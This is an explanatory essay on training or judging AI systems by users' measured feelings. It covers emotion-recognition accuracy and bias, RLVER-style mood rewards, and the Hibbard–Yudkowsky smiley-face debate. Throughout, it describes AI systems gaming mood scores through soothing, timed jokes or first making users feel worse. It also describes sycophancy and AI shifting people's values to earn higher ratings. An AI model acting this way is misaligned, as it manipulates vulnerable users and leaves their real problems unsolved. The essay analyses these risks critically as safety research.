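# Emotional-state targets for AI systems and the risk of affect engineering

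## What is an emotional-state target, and what is affect engineering?

An emotional-state target is a score for users' feelings that developers train an AI system to raise, or that they use to select or judge systems by how well they raise it. The score may come from software that reads emotion in a face, a voice or a line of text, from a person's own rating of their mood, or from a questionnaire on symptoms of depression or satisfaction with life. Companion apps, call centres and public therapy services already use such scores, which can rise even when nothing in the person's life has improved.

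*Affect* is psychologists' term for how a person feels at a given time. Affect engineering means shaping people's feelings without a matching change in their circumstances, the facts of life that feelings are about, such as health, money, work, housing and relationships. The shaping may be designed, or it may be a strategy that a system learns in training. The phrase is a working label, and whether a particular case is wrong takes a separate argument. A therapist who helps a widow live with her grief, for example, changes her feelings but cannot change her loss, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs her.

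To distinguish the terms, suppose a man who is two months behind on his rent tells an AI assistant about it. The assistant asks him to rate his mood from 0 to 10, and he answers 3. The company that runs the assistant would like a higher number. The assistant could help him claim housing support, soothe him, or tell him a joke and ask again while he is still laughing. Any of these might raise his rating to 6.

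### Emotion, mood, sentiment, life satisfaction, wellbeing

The man's 3 is only one of several things that someone could score about him, and the scores need not agree.

Psychologists tend to distinguish emotions from moods by whether the feeling is about something. An emotion is about something, as when a man feels a jolt of fear at seeing his landlord's name on his phone. A mood need not be, and it lasts longer, like a gloom that hangs over him for weeks and spoils things unrelated to rent. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories*, a review that follows the psychologist James Russell, makes this distinction and groups both under "core affect", which has two dimensions. Valence runs from displeasure to pleasure, and arousal runs from calm to activated. Anger and distress combine displeasure with high arousal, while sadness and lethargy combine it with low arousal. *Do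 we feel colours?*, a review of research on colour and emotion, puts more weight on speed and strength. It describes emotions as rapid, intense responses to a relevant change in one's surroundings, and moods as more diffuse and stable.

Surveys score feelings by asking about a short period. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), a set of questions that the intergovernmental economic organisation recommends to national statistics offices, covers how happy, worried, calm and sad people felt yesterday, each on its own scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time). The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) argues against a single scale from very sad to very happy because a person can be both happy and worried within one day. The man's 3 combines all his feelings into one figure, so it could mean panic or lethargy. The OECD also reserves its questions about yesterday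 for surveys of at least 2,000 people, because any one person may have had an unusual day. An assistant that asks one man once cannot average out an unusual day in this way.

Symptom questionnaires cover a longer period. The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire with nine questions, covers the past two weeks. Total scores range from 0 to 27, and higher scores mean worse symptoms. Nearly everyone feels sad at times, so sadness is a warning sign for mental health only when it is very frequent or very strong over a long period.

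A sentiment score is a number that a program assigns to speech or text for how positive or negative it sounds. For *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a program sort users' messages into five grades from "very negative" to "very positive", mapped the grades onto a scale from −1 to +1, and compared the first three messages of a conversation with the last three. Conversations about personal matters tended to end slightly higher than they began. Anthropic warned that this captures the language people used, not their emotional states, and the two can differ widely. The program's instructions, printed in Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), require it to ignore the subject matter altogether, and their worked example grades the sentence "I feel such peace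 thinking about death" as positive. This rule is defensible for measuring tone, but it would be alarming as a target for a system that talks to people in distress.

Life satisfaction is a judgement. The OECD asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", again on a scale from 0 to 10. According to the notes for interviewers, the question is meant to get a considered evaluation, not the respondent's current emotional state. The man could sensibly answer 7 on the evening he rates his mood at 3, if he is having a bad month in a life he is otherwise content with.

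Wellbeing is broader than any of these. The OECD framework includes income, health, skills, safety, the environment and social connections, as well as people's feelings and judgements about their lives. If the landlord evicts the man, his wellbeing has fallen even if he feels fine. No single question can measure wellbeing, so statisticians have to combine separate measures, some of which, such as his arrears, they could check without asking him how he feels.

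### Reward, release decision, performance indicator

Developers can use a score to change an AI system, most directly by making it the reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system tries out responses, each response receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make responses with higher rewards more likely. The designers don't have to specify how to get a high reward, and the system may find ways they never thought of.

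Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, built such a loop at the Chinese technology company Tencent. A person's real feelings are slow and expensive to collect, so they used a simulated user, a second language model that plays a person and reports that person's feelings as a number. Each simulated user has a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply from the model in training, the simulated user works out how the reply made it feel, moves its emotion score up or down between 0 and 100, and answers in character. The conversation runs for at most ten turns and stops early if the score falls to zero. The reward for the whole conversation is then

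r = e_T / 100,

where e_T is the emotion score at the end. The formula has no separate term for whether the person's problem got any smaller. The written instructions to the model point the same way: its goal is "to improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer".

Other researchers score emotions differently. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) describes a coarser reward of +1 if the simulated user's next emotion is positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. The method samples several replies to the same message and compares their rewards, so a reply gets credit for leaving the user happier than the alternatives would have. *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models manage other people's emotions, uses two scores from 0 to 100, one for how upset or resistant the user is and one for the user's willingness to engage with and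 trust the model, because the two do not always improve together.

Companies describe similar ambitions for live products, in less detail. Hume AI's *Emotional intelligence for any application* advertises a voice interface that learns from users' reactions by "optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". The companion app Replika sometimes interrupts a chat to ask "How does this conversation make you feel?" and lets users answer better, the same or worse. The company says the answers help train and improve its AI.

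A score can also shape a product without being used to train the model. Suppose a company gives two versions of its assistant to different groups of users, compares their average mood ratings and releases the version with the higher average. Although people choose which version to release, after enough rounds the product will have drifted towards whatever raises the ratings, much as it would under reinforcement learning. Replika does not say whether it uses its three-way question this way. In research, scores for evaluating models are easily adapted to train them. Wang and colleagues, for example, took their simulated user from a framework built to evaluate models and used it as a source of rewards.

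Managers use feeling scores to judge services and staff. Webex, which supplies call-centre software, gives each completed customer contact a sentiment score between −100 and +100 and suggests that supervisors use it in performance discussions with agents and teams. Public services use symptom questionnaires in a similar way. NHS England expects 68% of eligible referrals to its talking-therapy services to show "reliable improvement", meaning a significant change between a patient's first and last questionnaire scores. NHS Providers, which represents health-service trusts, gives the goal for the end of 2026/27 as 69%. The same kind of target could apply whether a person or an AI system delivers the therapy.

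### From circumstances to score

Whatever use people make of it, the score sits at the end of a chain:

circumstances → feeling → expression or report → score

The first link includes an intermediate step, appraisal. *Emotion Regulation Strategies in Educational, Work and Sport Contexts* sets out a standard model in which a person meets a situation, appraises what it means for their goals, and only then responds. The man owes two months' rent, judges that he may lose his flat, and feels dread. He types a terse message and the number 3. A program either stores the 3 or computes a number such as −0.5 from the message.

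Anyone who wants a higher score can intervene at any point along this chain. The assistant could work on the man's circumstances by finding out which benefit he qualifies for, taking him through the form and drafting a letter asking the landlord for more time. If the money arrives, he no longer has a reason for his dread, and his next answer of 6 reflects a change in his life.

If the assistant works on the feeling, it tells him that many people fall behind and that arrears do not make him a failure, and perhaps talks him through a breathing exercise. This eases his dread but leaves the debt unchanged. It is affect engineering by the definition above, though it may still be what he needs at two in the morning before he can face a form. A developer can instruct the assistant to soothe users, as the prompt in *RLVER* does, but a system can also develop this behavior without such instructions.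 Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, use the term "social reward hacking" for an AI that exploits social cues to raise its ratings, for example by mirroring users or by telling them what pleases them instead of what is true or useful (sycophancy).

The joke improves the man's report of his mood because the assistant asks at a good moment, but his mood over the evening has not changed. The example is slightly impure, because he does feel better for a minute or so. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of how feelings enter into judgements, distinguishes integral affect, which comes from the thing a person is judging, from incidental affect, which comes from something else but still influences the judgement, as the laugh does here.

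Survey research has clearer cases, where answers change but feelings presumably do not. People report higher subjective wellbeing over the telephone than face to face, according to the OECD, which also advises against placing such questions straight after ones about income or victimisation. People also often open a conversation by describing what is wrong and then discuss it in more neutral language, as Anthropic points out, so a sentiment score can rise while the writer feels just as bad. Such a gain is not affect engineering in the strict sense, because nobody's feelings have changed. But a system trained on the score gets the same reward for a rise from 3 to 6 whether or not anyone feels better.

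The mood rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for how the man is doing. Proxies are unavoidable, and a rough one can work well as long as nobody optimizes for it. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. Before anyone rewards the assistant for high ratings, well-timed jokes are rare, and a 6 is fair evidence that the man is doing better. Rewarding the assistant for 6s may make such jokes common, and a 6 is then weaker evidence of improvement.

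Measuring how an assistant affects people requires an experiment. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance, so the groups differ on average only in the treatment they receive, and a later difference in outcomes is probably due to that treatment. Phang and colleagues report a trial in which 981 people used different configurations of ChatGPT over 28 days. They also analysed more than three million ordinary conversations, but without random assignment it is hard to tell cause from effect. If heavy users show more signs of dependence, heavy use may have made them dependent, or dependent people may use the product more.

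Trials often report an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the average mood rating is 5.5 for people with the assistant and 4.5 for people without it, and the standard deviation is 2, then *d* is 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An assistant could produce a *d* of 0.5 by helping people pay overdue rent, by soothing them well, or by asking about their mood at a favorable moment. To tell these apart, researchers would have to check the arrears and ask about mood again some weeks later, at a time the assistant did not choose.

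## How well can machines measure what people feel?

Asking people how they feel is slow, and many soon stop answering. The alternative is software that infers a feeling from something a person does anyway, such as talking, typing or looking into a camera.

Engineers have worked on such software for about thirty years. Rosalind Picard, an engineer at MIT, named the field in a 1995 technical report, *Affective Computing*, and published a book with the same title in 1997. Her definition covered computing that relates to, arises from or influences emotion, so changing people's feelings was part of the subject from the start. In a later article, also titled *Affective Computing*, Picard (2010) recalls a newspaper story about an earlier device, the inventor Manfred Clynes's "sentograph". A person pressed a finger against a fixed button, and slight changes in the direction of the pressure formed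 characteristic patterns for joy, anger and reverence.

In *Digital Processing of Affective Signals*, Healey and Picard (1998) recorded four body signals, including skin conductivity and breathing, from a user who deliberately expressed emotions. They trained a program to tell the emotions apart from these signals. They could check its classifications against the emotion the user intended to express, but the user did not necessarily feel that emotion.

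Today's systems are far more capable, but most of them still have this difficulty. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) divides the field's history into three periods. At first, engineers chose which features of a face or voice a program should use. Then neural networks learned the features from data, but each network could give only the kind of answer it was trained to give. Now large language models with added image and sound inputs accept almost any mixture of evidence and can return an emotion word, a set of numbers or a paragraph of explanation.

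### What goes in and what comes out

Software that reads faces often works in two steps. It first finds muscle movements in a video, using a numbered list that psychologists call the Facial Action Coding System. Movement 6 raises the cheeks, and movement 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. The software then turns movements into emotions, so that 6 and 12 together count as happiness. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, 2019), a long review of research on faces, reports that software's agreement with expert coders on the first step was above 90% when faces were posed, well lit and turned to the camera. In a 2017 contest with less controlled images, agreement fell below 83%. Software has probably improved since then, but detecting movements more accurately does not improve the rules for turning them into emotions.

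Another design predicts emotion labels without first measuring facial muscle movements. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) used a network trained on 342,546 ratings of short face clips from YouTube. The raters were English speakers in India, who ticked every label they thought fitted each face. For a new face, the network predicts the share of raters who would tick each label.

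Models that estimate emotion from the voice take a sound recording as input, and their training labels usually come from listeners. One widely used collection, MSP-Podcast, has 237 hours of podcast speech cut into about 150,000 segments. Listeners rated the speaker's valence and arousal (which speech researchers call activation), and a model trained on the collection returns one number for valence and one for arousal.

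Text takes less computing power to process than speech. The simplest method uses a dictionary that gives each word a valence, and averages the values across a message. A language model can instead read the whole message and pick an emotion from a list. Voice assistants can use both words and tone, but these sometimes disagree. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) measured how far apart the two were in acted, televised and spontaneous speech, and found that audio models made more mistakes as the gap grew. Earlier experiments cited in the paper may explain this. When researchers made words and tone conflict, the models mostly followed the words, even when told to trust the voice. They would have trouble with a man behind on his rent who says "I'm fine, thanks" in a flat voice. Yet one of the same models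 was right about 91% of the time on recordings of people speaking lines written to express a single emotion.

Wristbands and electrodes record sweat, heartbeat or brain activity. Researchers label each recording with an emotion based on either the participant's own report or what the participant was shown. Under the second method, a recording made during a frightening clip is labeled as fear. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily pattern that reliably identifies one emotion. In anger, for example, skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same.

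Picard's *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion* presents self-report as a second route, alongside sensing. On a phone, an app prompts the user several times a day to tap a number, producing a series of ratings with no machine inference. The errors come from the users, who ignore prompts when they are busy or upset and may shade their answers if they know what the answers are for.

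### How often do angry people scowl?

Much face-reading software relies on the idea that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger or a wide-eyed gasp for fear. The largest statistical summary in Barrett and colleagues' review covers 76 studies and 4,487 participants. During episodes of six emotions, people made the expected face more often than chance would produce, but only 22% of the time on average, and between 11% and 35% depending on the emotion.

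Popular accounts differ on how often people scowl when angry. Barrett puts the figure at about 25% in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30%, and *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, an essay on Pocket, gives about 35%. The essay counts partial scowls, which may explain some of the difference.

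People also scowl when they are not angry, for instance when they concentrate. Most studies don't report how often that happens, so it is hard to know how reliably a scowl indicates anger. Suppose a worker is angry in 50 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 30% of those, or 15 times. If she also scowls in 5% of the other 950 moments, that adds about 48 scowls. Software that treats every scowl as anger would be wrong about three times in four, even though she is six times as likely to scowl when angry.

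Smiles have a similar problem. Two field studies in the review looked for the supposedly genuine smile, with raised cheeks, on judo fighters who had just won. Only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than reported happiness did. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the technology detects facial movements, not emotional expressions.

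*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review, describes the classic reply from researchers who believe in basic emotions. Members of an isolated community in Papua New Guinea showed what their faces would look like if, for example, their child had died, and Americans recognised the emotions with high accuracy. But these faces were posed on request, and according to Barrett and colleagues, poses may show what people believe about expressions more than what faces do during real emotions. Poses also vary, even among trained performers. In the photographs studied for *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, actors responding to detailed scenarios portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency.

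Cowen and colleagues offer a stronger defence. They drop the six fixed faces and look for looser patterns across many more emotions. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos, and the viewers' reports of what they felt. A model using one American viewer's face could predict the average feeling a video produced with a correlation of 0.26, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was 0.70 when the model used the averaged faces of many American viewers, after an adjustment for sampling error. In Japan the two figures were 0.14 and 0.80.

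Faces do carry information about feelings, but the higher figures describe videos. They show that many viewers' faces, taken together, can reveal which clip people find sad, which is useful to an advertiser testing commercials, but not that one face can reveal whether its owner is sad. The participants were also told to use their faces expressively, and several of the researchers worked for Hume AI, which sells emotion-reading software. When the task is to read one person from one recording, the defenders' results are not far from the critics'.

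### Looking sad and feeling sad

To train a classifier, developers need examples labeled with the right answer, known as ground truth. They usually can't ask the person who had the feeling, so they pay observers to label recordings. The system learns to predict what observers would say. If a man smiles at the camera out of politeness and the observers label him "happy", a system that returns "happy" is scored as accurate.

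*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested how well voice and text models trained on observers' labels match speakers' own ratings. Its measure of agreement is 1 when two sets of ratings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. On a collection of unscripted monologues whose speakers rated themselves straight afterwards, a voice model's agreement about activation was 0.48 with observers but 0.03 with the speakers. Agreement with the speakers about valence was higher, at roughly 0.3 for most models.

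The weak agreement can hardly be blamed on the models, since human observers' ratings matched the speakers' own no better, with agreement of about zero for activation and 0.30 for valence. In a second collection, of acted conversations, observers and speakers agreed much more, at 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. But those speakers had rated themselves while watching their own recordings, which made them partly observers too.

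One result is more encouraging for anyone building a support service. On the monologues, the best model's agreement on valence reached 0.8 when the speaker was talking about something of great personal importance, but it was near zero on trivial matters. This pattern needs confirming, because a language model judged what counted as important and the researchers only lightly checked its judgments. Still, a person describing an eviction notice is plausibly easier to read than one chatting about the weather.

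The results for written text are similar. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from 123 social media users, who ticked the emotions each of their own posts expressed from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. The researchers scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the writer's emotions that a labeller finds with the share of the labeller's answers that are right. People of the writer's own age group, gender and race scored 0.32, other people 0.28, and the language models 0.40. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that its model reads emotions better than humans do, even though the models missed about half of the emotions the writers had ticked.

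Self-report is the best available standard for what someone feels, but it is imperfect. Barrett and colleagues point out that people can have an emotion without noticing it, and some cannot put their emotions into words.

Broader tests score models against existing labels, which mostly come from observers. In *MME-Emotion*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on about 6,500 video clips. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised 39.3% of the emotions, and the average was 29.4%. Google has since released much stronger models, which may well do better. A higher score would show closer agreement with the labels, but it would not close the gap between the labels and what people feel.

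### Anger that is not there

Observers misjudge the emotions of some groups more often than those of others. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, compared emotion classifiers on tweets from Los Angeles in General American English and in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. For tweets with many features of the dialect, they treated only the labels of African American annotators who speak it as correct. Among tweets that contained no anger, SpanEmo, a popular text classifier, detected anger in 25% of those in General American English and 60% of those in African American English.

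Swearing accounts for part of the gap. Both the models and the annotators from outside the community relied more on profanity as a cue than the African American annotators did, and profanity in the dialect is often friendly or merely emphatic. The sample was small, with 875 labelled tweets from 2010 to 2014 and only three annotators from the community, so the exact rates may not carry over to other text, but the gap is too wide to dismiss because of the sample size.

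AI models can also learn to associate emotions with gender from their training data. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), a study of a huge collection of web images used to train AI systems, reports that men are overrepresented among faces classed as angry or disgusted, and women among faces classed as happy. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) describes one possible remedy, in which researchers swap or remove the gender in image captions, keep the emotion labels, and train the model further on the altered captions.

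### Which errors average out

A company that scores millions of conversations may not mind getting individual ones wrong, because random errors are as likely to be too high as too low and cancel out in an average. In the webcam study, one American viewer's recording captured 14.5% of the variation in expression that mattered for predicting the average feeling. By Cowen and colleagues' formula, the average of ten viewers would capture 63%, and the average of fifty would capture 89%.

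Systematic errors do not cancel. A score has three parts:

score = feeling + systematic error + random error

Averaging over more people reduces only the last part. Suppose a classifier learned from posts in which exclamation marks accompanied joy, so it adds 0.3 points to a ten-point mood score for each one. A company tries two versions of its assistant. Version A helps people with their problems and raises their actual mood by 0.2 points. Version B doesn't change their mood, but it writes in a bubbly style that users copy, so each user types one extra exclamation mark. The scores of B's users rise by 0.3 points, while those of A's users rise by only 0.2.

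If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the company tries each version on 50 users, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.4, four times the 0.1-point gap. B comes out ahead in about 60% of such trials. With 10,000 users each, the standard error falls to 0.03 and B almost always comes out ahead, even though it is the worse product.

Reinforcement learning is also vulnerable to consistent errors in an emotion classifier. Random errors slow training but don't steer it, because they push the system in different directions after different replies. But if the classifier consistently gives higher scores to messages with exclamation marks, the system learns to do whatever makes users type them. This can happen even when the classifier is highly accurate on ordinary text, because that accuracy is weak evidence of how well it scores text that a system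 has learned to elicit.

Errors that differ between groups are also systematic. In a call centre, a classifier with SpanEmo's error rates would label as angry 25 of every 100 calm customers who spoke General American English and 60 of every 100 who spoke African American English. Averaging over a year of calls would not remove that gap. Software that routes calls to reduce measured anger could then improve its figures by sending speakers of African American English elsewhere.

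### When people know about the score

So far, the people being measured have behaved as they would have anyway. Once they know a score has consequences, they can also change what they show, which people learn to do early. In an experiment that Barrett and colleagues describe, preschool children opened a beautifully wrapped gift and found something disappointing, for instance broken sunglasses. With a smiling adult watching, they smiled and said thank you, but their eyes stayed down and their shoulders slumped. Adults can produce even the cheek-raising smile at will.

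Canon's subsidiary in Beijing fitted its offices with smile-recognition cameras that, according to press reports in 2021, let employees enter or book a meeting room only if they smiled. The cameras could detect a smile but not whether the employee felt happy, so someone who was tired after a bad night's sleep could still get in by smiling briefly.

Some call centres judge agents by sentiment scores that depend on what their customers say. Agents can raise their scores by solving the customer's problem, but also by coaxing the caller into a cheerful goodbye or passing the angriest callers to a colleague.

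For *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Nazanin Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers, who saw emotion AI as a deep invasion of privacy. The researchers found that it may enforce emotional labour, the work of displaying the feelings a job requires, and that workers may perform the required emotion to keep their real feelings from the employer. Fifteen interviews can't show how common this is, but workers have reason to be careful. For *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace* (2023), Karen Boyd and Andalibi examined 86 patent applications, and many of the proposed systems would take or prompt actions affecting people's jobs.

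*My Boss the Computer* (2021), a study of attitudes to automated management, reports that the use of emotional AI at work was growing worldwide but that its impact on individual workers was understudied. The EU has since banned most emotion recognition in workplaces, but employers elsewhere can often still use it.

Performing also ruins the measurement. When everyone in an office smiles for the camera, smiling doesn't distinguish contented workers from exhausted ones, so an employer who installed the system to find out who was struggling can no longer tell.

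## Why would a system change the feeling and leave its cause alone?

An assistant can learn to neglect a man's rent without being told to, because training favours whatever raises the score most, and comfort can raise it more than practical help does. The example of the man who is two months behind illustrates this with made-up numbers.

Suppose the assistant has time to do one thing in a chat with a man in debt. Soothing him lifts his mood by 2 points at the end of the chat but has no effect a month later, when he still owes the money. Helping him claim housing support lifts his mood by 0.5 points at the end of the chat, because filling in forms is tedious. But the claim has a 0.4 probability of succeeding, which would lift his mood a month later by 3 points, so the expected lift at that point is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points.

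The third option, the joke, changes only the rating. The assistant asks him to rate his mood while he is laughing, and he rates it 2.5 points higher.

| What the assistant does | Rating at end of chat | Expected rating a month later | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothes him | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Helps with the claim | +0.5 | +1.2 | +1.7 |
| Jokes, then asks, both times | +2.5 | +2.5 | +5 |
| Jokes once; someone else asks later | +2.5 | 0 | +2.5 |

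With the jokes excluded, soothing beats helping by 1.5 points if the developer scores only the end of the chat, as Tencent's *RLVER* does with its simulated users. If only the later rating counts, helping wins by 1.2. If the developer adds the two ratings together, soothing still wins, by 2 to 1.7. To reverse this, the later rating would have to count more than 1.25 times as much as the earlier one, and reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight. A third rating after two months would also put helping ahead if the benefit lasted, because its total would rise to 2.9.

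The joke scores higher than helping on every measure if the assistant chooses when to ask for the rating. Waiting a month doesn't prevent this, because the assistant can tell another joke just before asking. The delay does work if somebody else asks at a fixed time and the developer ignores the first rating.

A system scored on the change in a user's mood can also raise its score by making the user feel worse first. *RLVER* avoids this by rewarding the final level, but many evaluations compare the end of a conversation with its beginning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may make messes to clean. Similarly, an assistant rewarded for improving mood could get a man facing eviction to picture it in detail, and then calm him down.

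The result also depends on what the assistant can do and how long each option takes, so some of what looks like a bad incentive is due to poor tools and a short chat. If the assistant has no way to fill in a form, it can't learn to do so, even from a perfect score taken a month later. If it has a direct link to the council's claims system and can finish in two turns, it may have time to soothe him as well, and the conflict largely disappears.

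The result also depends on how strongly the system optimises. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses a standard formula in which optimisation multiplies the probability of each response by e^(k × score), where k is how strongly the score drives the choice, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an untrained assistant soothes half the time and helps half the time, and the developer scores the end of the chat. At k = 1 it soothes 82% of the time, and at k = 3 about 99%. The man's average lift a month later falls from 0.6 points to 0.22 and then to 0.01, while the score keeps going up.

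### Whose standard counts?

Soothing wears off, so a later rating reveals it. Suppose instead that over many chats the assistant persuades the man that a settled home doesn't matter much. He loses the flat, moves onto a friend's sofa and truthfully answers 6. The feeling is real, but the assistant has changed the standard by which he judges his life.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem formally. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one fixed rule to turn events into rewards. In the paper's model, the rule is R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so the same event can earn different rewards depending on which state of mind is used to judge it.

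In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that calming her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. She ends up eating badly but truly satisfied, which would have horrified her when she made the request.

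One possible standard is the person's own view at each moment. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points for showing him the first one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further one at 100. The system is back to zero after the second and ahead after the third. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in a simple class of cases where the change is permanent, a system that plans far enough ahead will change the person if the changed person can yield a higher average reward than the unchanged one ever could.

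Planning less far ahead removes this incentive but creates others. Clickbait gets a click now but loses trust later, so only a short-sighted system would choose it. The same is true of soothing the man, which makes him feel better now but leaves the cause of his distress in place.

The developer could instead judge everything by the standard the person had at the start. That protects Bob, provided he starts using the system before he believes in conspiracies. But a therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences may keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he endorsed on the first day and would later have questioned. Following a person's initial preferences can even make him miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that follows this ambition pushes him to become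 one, and keeps him at it even though he turns out to hate the life.

Letting the person judge at the end is worse in one respect, because the system may already have changed the person who is judging it. Carroll and colleagues consider this the closest match to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. They compare eight standards, including some designed to remove the incentive to influence people, and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing.

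They also show that we can't tell from the mathematics which influence is acceptable. With the same numbers as in Bob's case but a different story, the influence can look good. A therapist who helps a widow accept her loss also changes what she needs to consider her life good. The difference is that the man could have kept his flat, which a mood score doesn't record.

### Tiny smiling faces

Researchers argued about an extreme version of this problem long before anyone could build the man's assistant. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought fixed laws for robots would fail because a superintelligent machine could look for loopholes in them. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) proposed giving machines emotional values instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would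 then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, which would get positive reinforcement when people were happy. He also suggested using predictions of future happiness, health and wealth. He warned against using a single number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI risk at the non-profit Singularity Institute, objected on a mailing list in May 2003. He wrote that "euphoride", an imaginary happiness drug, would satisfy this target, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins. Unlike the drug, the mannequins would change the score without changing the feeling.

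Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that an intelligent mind looks further ahead than this. It would build a model of the world that associates happiness with family, food, shelter, freedom and meaningful work, much as a baby's liking for milk and warmth grows into a richer love of its mother. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. The example depends on his caring about his wife as well as the sound. The dispute was over whether any truly intelligent machine would develop such wider values, as Hibbard expected.

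The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter in which he asked whether Hibbard's machine would cover the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) answered in an email thread, *Two draft papers*, that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled. His *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory, since the machine was clever enough to control the galaxy but couldn't tell a smiley from a face. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later critique of such scenarios, calls this reaction the majority lay opinion.

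Yudkowsky (2006), in the same thread, agreed that the machine could tell them apart, but he worried about how it would classify the smiley. Suppose its training examples are three smiles marked as positive, and various dogs, cats, boats and a car marked as negative. "Human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all of these examples. The examples don't show which rule their author had in mind, and more computing power doesn't help.

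Such a mistake could also go unnoticed for years. In an earlier message, Yudkowsky pointed out that a young, weak machine can't make molecular faces, so nobody marks one as wrong. By the time it can, it is too late to correct it.

Hibbard replied that people agree on most classifications, including that a smiley is not a human being, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do. He had also given up hard-wiring by 2004, when he published a design in which one set of learning processes keeps learning from people what happiness looks like and another learns how to produce it. Yudkowsky thought this only shifted the problem to the reward for agreement, because a machine could manufacture agreement, for instance with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

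In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) supposes that a machine that seeks smiles has a perfect concept of a human smile. He argues that it would behave well as long as pleasing people was the only way it could get smiles. Once it had better technology, it would tear off people's faces, fix them in a permanent smile and start copying them.

*Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) quotes a less gory version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine told to make us smile would "paralyze human facial musculatures into constant beaming smiles". Better recognition doesn't help here either, because the smiles and the faces are real.

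Hibbard was largely right about recognition. Today's language models can tell a smiley from a happy person and explain why a paralysed grin isn't happiness. Yudkowsky relied heavily on how hard it would be to convey such distinctions through examples, and that part of his argument looks weaker now. His point about the perfect smile detector still holds, because a system rewarded for smiles is rewarded for them however well it can recognise happiness. That ability protects people only if it affects what the system does.

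Heylighen (2026) sides with the sceptics in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that language models absorb human values from their training text, have no drives of their own and get their goals from users' prompts. But he accepts that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, is a real problem. His argument also fits the man's assistant poorly, because a developer who trains it on mood ratings has added a goal that the man never typed.

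Hibbard himself later identified the problem that Carroll and colleagues would formalise. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), he considered an AI that maximises people's future ratings of their lives, and concluded that it would be motivated to change people's values to ones that were easier to satisfy. He proposed having models of present people explore simulations of possible futures and rate those futures by their present values.

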